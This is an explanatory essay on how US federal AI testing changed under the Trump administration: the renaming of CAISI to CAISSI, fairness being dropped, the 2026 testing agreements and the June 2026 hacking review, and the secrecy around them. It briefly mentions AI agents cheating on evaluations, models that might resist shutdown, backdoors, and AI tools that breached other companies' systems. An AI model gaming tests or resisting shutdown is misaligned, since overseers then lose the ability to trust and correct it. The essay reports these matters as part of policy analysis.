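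These tests show that a federal agency can define a political slant, count it and publish the result. But testing for Chinese propaganda is easier than testing for American political bias. CAISI compared answers with a list of narratives that it considered misleading, and few Americans in either party would defend the Chinese government's version of events. A similar list for American politics would require federal employees to decide which Republican and Democratic talking points are misleading, and the party that fared worse would call that censorship. Even CAISI's existing testing may not continue. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked Lutnick in August why CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

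### Fairness and safety as separate objections

The unnamed researcher who predicted that AI would be "unfair" and "unsafe" conflated the fairness objection, which is about discrimination happening now, with the safety objection, which is about catastrophes that may never happen.

The rewrite could harm fairness research without harming tests for catastrophic risks. Outsiders can often audit a product for discrimination with the same access as any customer, so fairness research mainly needs NIST to keep it on the agenda, and the rewrite removed it. Tests for catastrophic risks depend more on expert staff and on the institute's separate testing agreements, which the rewrite did not change.

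Mass firings were a bigger threat to safety than the new wording. Fortune (2025) quoted Jason Green-Lowe, who led the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, on the danger of "thoughtlessly crippling the only office protecting us against catastrophe". He was responding in February to the reported job cuts, before the new agreement became public.

The two objections overlap because both kinds of work depend on someone testing models before the public uses them. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix he hoped the idea of such testing would survive the change of government, and noted that a California safety bill had relied on it without addressing discrimination. Testing had better political prospects than work on discrimination. In May 2025, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee on China jointly urged the Commerce Department to expand the institute's role, citing the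 threat to national security from Chinese AI (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

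## What the government did about AI testing afterwards

The federal government kept testing AI models for danger, though readers of the *Wired* report in March 2025 might have expected it to stop. By May 2026 it had testing agreements with five AI developers, up from two under Biden. Readers might also have expected the government to stop working on fairness. That prediction has held up better, but NIST has not yet finished the document that would settle it.

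### The institute loses the word "safety"

In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the administration was about to choose that name, and that a draft press release kept the institute's responsibilities largely the same. In June, Lutnick instead chose a name without "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

According to a task list reprinted by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, the new center, CAISI, would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This work was close to what the institute had been doing under its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

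Other tasks were new. CAISI would compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign AI, and search rivals' models for backdoors (hidden features that let an outsider take control). It would also resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". That last aim is awkward to announce because other countries have to agree to an international standard. The list no longer included standards for authenticating AI-generated content, one of the institute's original jobs.

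The word "demonstrable" could exclude many risks from CAISI's testing. A tester can demonstrate today that a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, but can't easily demonstrate that some future model would resist being shut down. Under a strict reading, CAISI would have to wait for evidence of a danger before testing for it, even though testing is often how people get that evidence.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was not worried. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quotes him calling the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He also wanted Congress to give the center more money and authority, so he had a reason to be diplomatic.

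### The unfinished revision of the Risk Management Framework

In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to cut misinformation, DEI and climate change from its Risk Management Framework. This could matter more than the consortium's agreement, because NIST wrote the framework for any organization that builds or uses AI.

NIST has apparently not published the revision. In August 2026 its *AI Risk Management Framework* website still described the new version as "in progress", and no finished text had appeared publicly by early December, more than 16 months after the instruction. Deleting three subjects should take less time than writing the whole framework, though this pace is not unusually slow for NIST, which took 18 months to produce the original in a process involving more than 240 organizations.

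In the meantime, NIST still offers the 2023 text of its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*. Under one section, Govern 3, organizations should prioritize "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" when they manage AI risks. The framework also describes trustworthy AI systems as fair, "with their harmful biases managed".

The White House did not mention fairness or harmful bias in its instruction. NIST could therefore follow the exact wording by deleting Govern 3 and the passages on misinformation and climate, while keeping its advice on harmful bias. It could also remove fairness altogether, as it did from the consortium's list of skills. NIST has not yet published a revision, so fairness remains in its best-known guidance on AI.

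### Mythos and the agreements of May 2026

The politics of testing changed because of one model, Anthropic's Mythos. According to Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Mythos could find and exploit serious software flaws, and Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release publicly. Such a model could help a bank find flaws in its own systems, or help a thief find them before the bank does.

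In early May, the Commerce Department announced that CAISI had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release and do related research. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued, but CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The administration had meanwhile labeled Anthropic a national security threat for refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and part of the government was trying to exclude the company while CAISI tested its models.

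CAISI also announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. The total may include work from before the 2025 renaming, but it suggests that testing continued.

In *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, Goldman (2026) described an administration close to adopting many of the policies it had criticized. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said officials were considering a process under which models would reach the public "after they've been proven safe", like drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called this a "180" but feared evaluations would become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield".

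### How the June 2026 review works

The White House drafted an executive order on testing in May and invited AI executives to the signing, then abruptly postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2. The main difference was that the government's early access to a model fell from up to 90 days to up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

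The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary procedure:

1. Officials build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and choose the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on meets that definition. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other security officials and the president's science adviser.
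3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power grids.

The 30 days come before the limited release to partners, not before the public launch. If a developer plans to give a model to several security firms on October 1 and to everyone else on November 1, the government could have it from the beginning of September, two months before the public does.

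This is much weaker than drug approval. The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, but Trump stated that his order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of models. He also did not specify what happens if the NSA finds something alarming, so a developer could release a model despite a warning.

The order also assigns CAISI no role by name, although CAISI had spent two years building relationships with developers before testing became a presidential priority. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security run the process, and the Commerce Department is one of several bodies they consult.

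The review covers only hacking, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall below the threshold. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreement with the developer, so the government needs both the review and the agreements to cover the three dangers it named in 2025.

### Secrecy and a missing director

The center reportedly received an order in June to stop publishing its evaluations. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. An Associated Press story of November 8, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), still described the center as having stopped publishing its research.

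That description is out of date or too broad. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai did not release until August 14. It also lists advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI. The advice and the draft guide both carry a name the center did not have before the end of September, so NIST must have published them after that.

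It is less clear whether CAISI has resumed publishing on American models. NIST's summaries of assessments since June name only two models, both from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI has been told to promote American AI, so it may prefer to publicize the faults of Chinese models. Another possible reason is that developers give CAISI confidential access to unreleased models and might withdraw it if the results became public. Anyone can download the Chinese models, so CAISI can test them without permission.

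The center also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, held the job for four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reported that nobody had given a reason. The head of NIST has filled in since then. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

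The White House finished designing the voluntary tests by the August 1 deadline. It did not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Only days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*), which made the secrecy look worse.

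In early September, several federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the White House framework for testing AI models, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). A week later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished. No public version seems to have followed.

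There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on them and a hostile government could learn what American officials worry about. The case for hiding the procedure is much weaker, because publishing the rules for choosing trusted partners would reveal no test questions and would help outsiders see whether officials favored particular companies, the abuse Chowdhury feared.

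### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Dickey's *AI by any other name*, the order left existing legal definitions alone for the time being. But it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

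Those 60 days ran out in late November. On December 6, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI", even though Trump had called people who did not use the new term "the enemy". Trump thought the new term was more accurate, saying, "It's not artificial, it's super."

NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as in June 2025, in almost the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI". This change of vocabulary kept every subject of the center's work, whereas in March 2025 NIST deleted "AI fairness" from the consortium's agreement without adding an equivalent term.

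The new term may still do some harm because it is ambiguous. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect far beyond any human's, which some think could escape human control. A federal report on "SI risks" could now be about that or about a faulty program for sorting job applications.

### Closer to the White House

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

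Critics worry that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Nobody has yet given an example of an altered finding, and the accounts of the new arrangement come from anonymous sources.

CAISI never had much formal independence because no law of its own protected it. But it was part of a measurement agency with a reputation for keeping politics out of its results. If its staff answer to the president's advisers, companies can more easily dismiss bad results as political and will find it harder to persuade foreign customers to trust good ones.

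### What remains of the old agenda

The table covers the main subjects of the Biden-era institute, its consortium and the Risk Management Framework.

| Subject | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hacking | Survived and grew; CAISSI tests for it, and it is the only subject of the June 2026 review |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Survived as a task of CAISSI and of one consortium group |
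| AI fairness | Dropped from the consortium's skills and absent from CAISSI's tasks; still in the 2023 framework |
| Misinformation | Mostly dropped; due for removal from the framework, but one consortium group studies it for intelligence analysts |
| Deception by AI models and loss of human control | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because the center does some work relevant to loss of control, but the subject is not among its stated tasks and the work does not amount to a public program. NIST asks CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. The center has also written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which is a problem with American models as much as Chinese ones, and its advice on incidents during training and testing could help a developer that loses control of its model. The breaches that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in the summer make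 it harder to argue that the risk is not yet "demonstrable".

Carson took the view in 2025 that the administration had mainly changed the terminology. The agreements of May 2026 support this view, because officials who disliked the word "safety" ended up testing more companies' models for many of the same dangers. Another interpretation is that the administration dropped whole subjects. Goldman noted that the renewed push for testing had less to do with ethics or existential danger than with immediate threats to national security, and no part of it concerns whether AI treats people fairly.

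The first reading fits the institute best, because its main job was always to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. The second fits the consortium, where fairness had its own place. This evidence covers only NIST and the White House's policy on testing, so it doesn't show that fairness has vanished from federal work as a whole. But safety testing had a better chance of surviving under this administration than fairness testing did. Officials could keep testing whether a model can break into a power station by calling it security, but they had no such name for testing whether a hiring program rates women lower.
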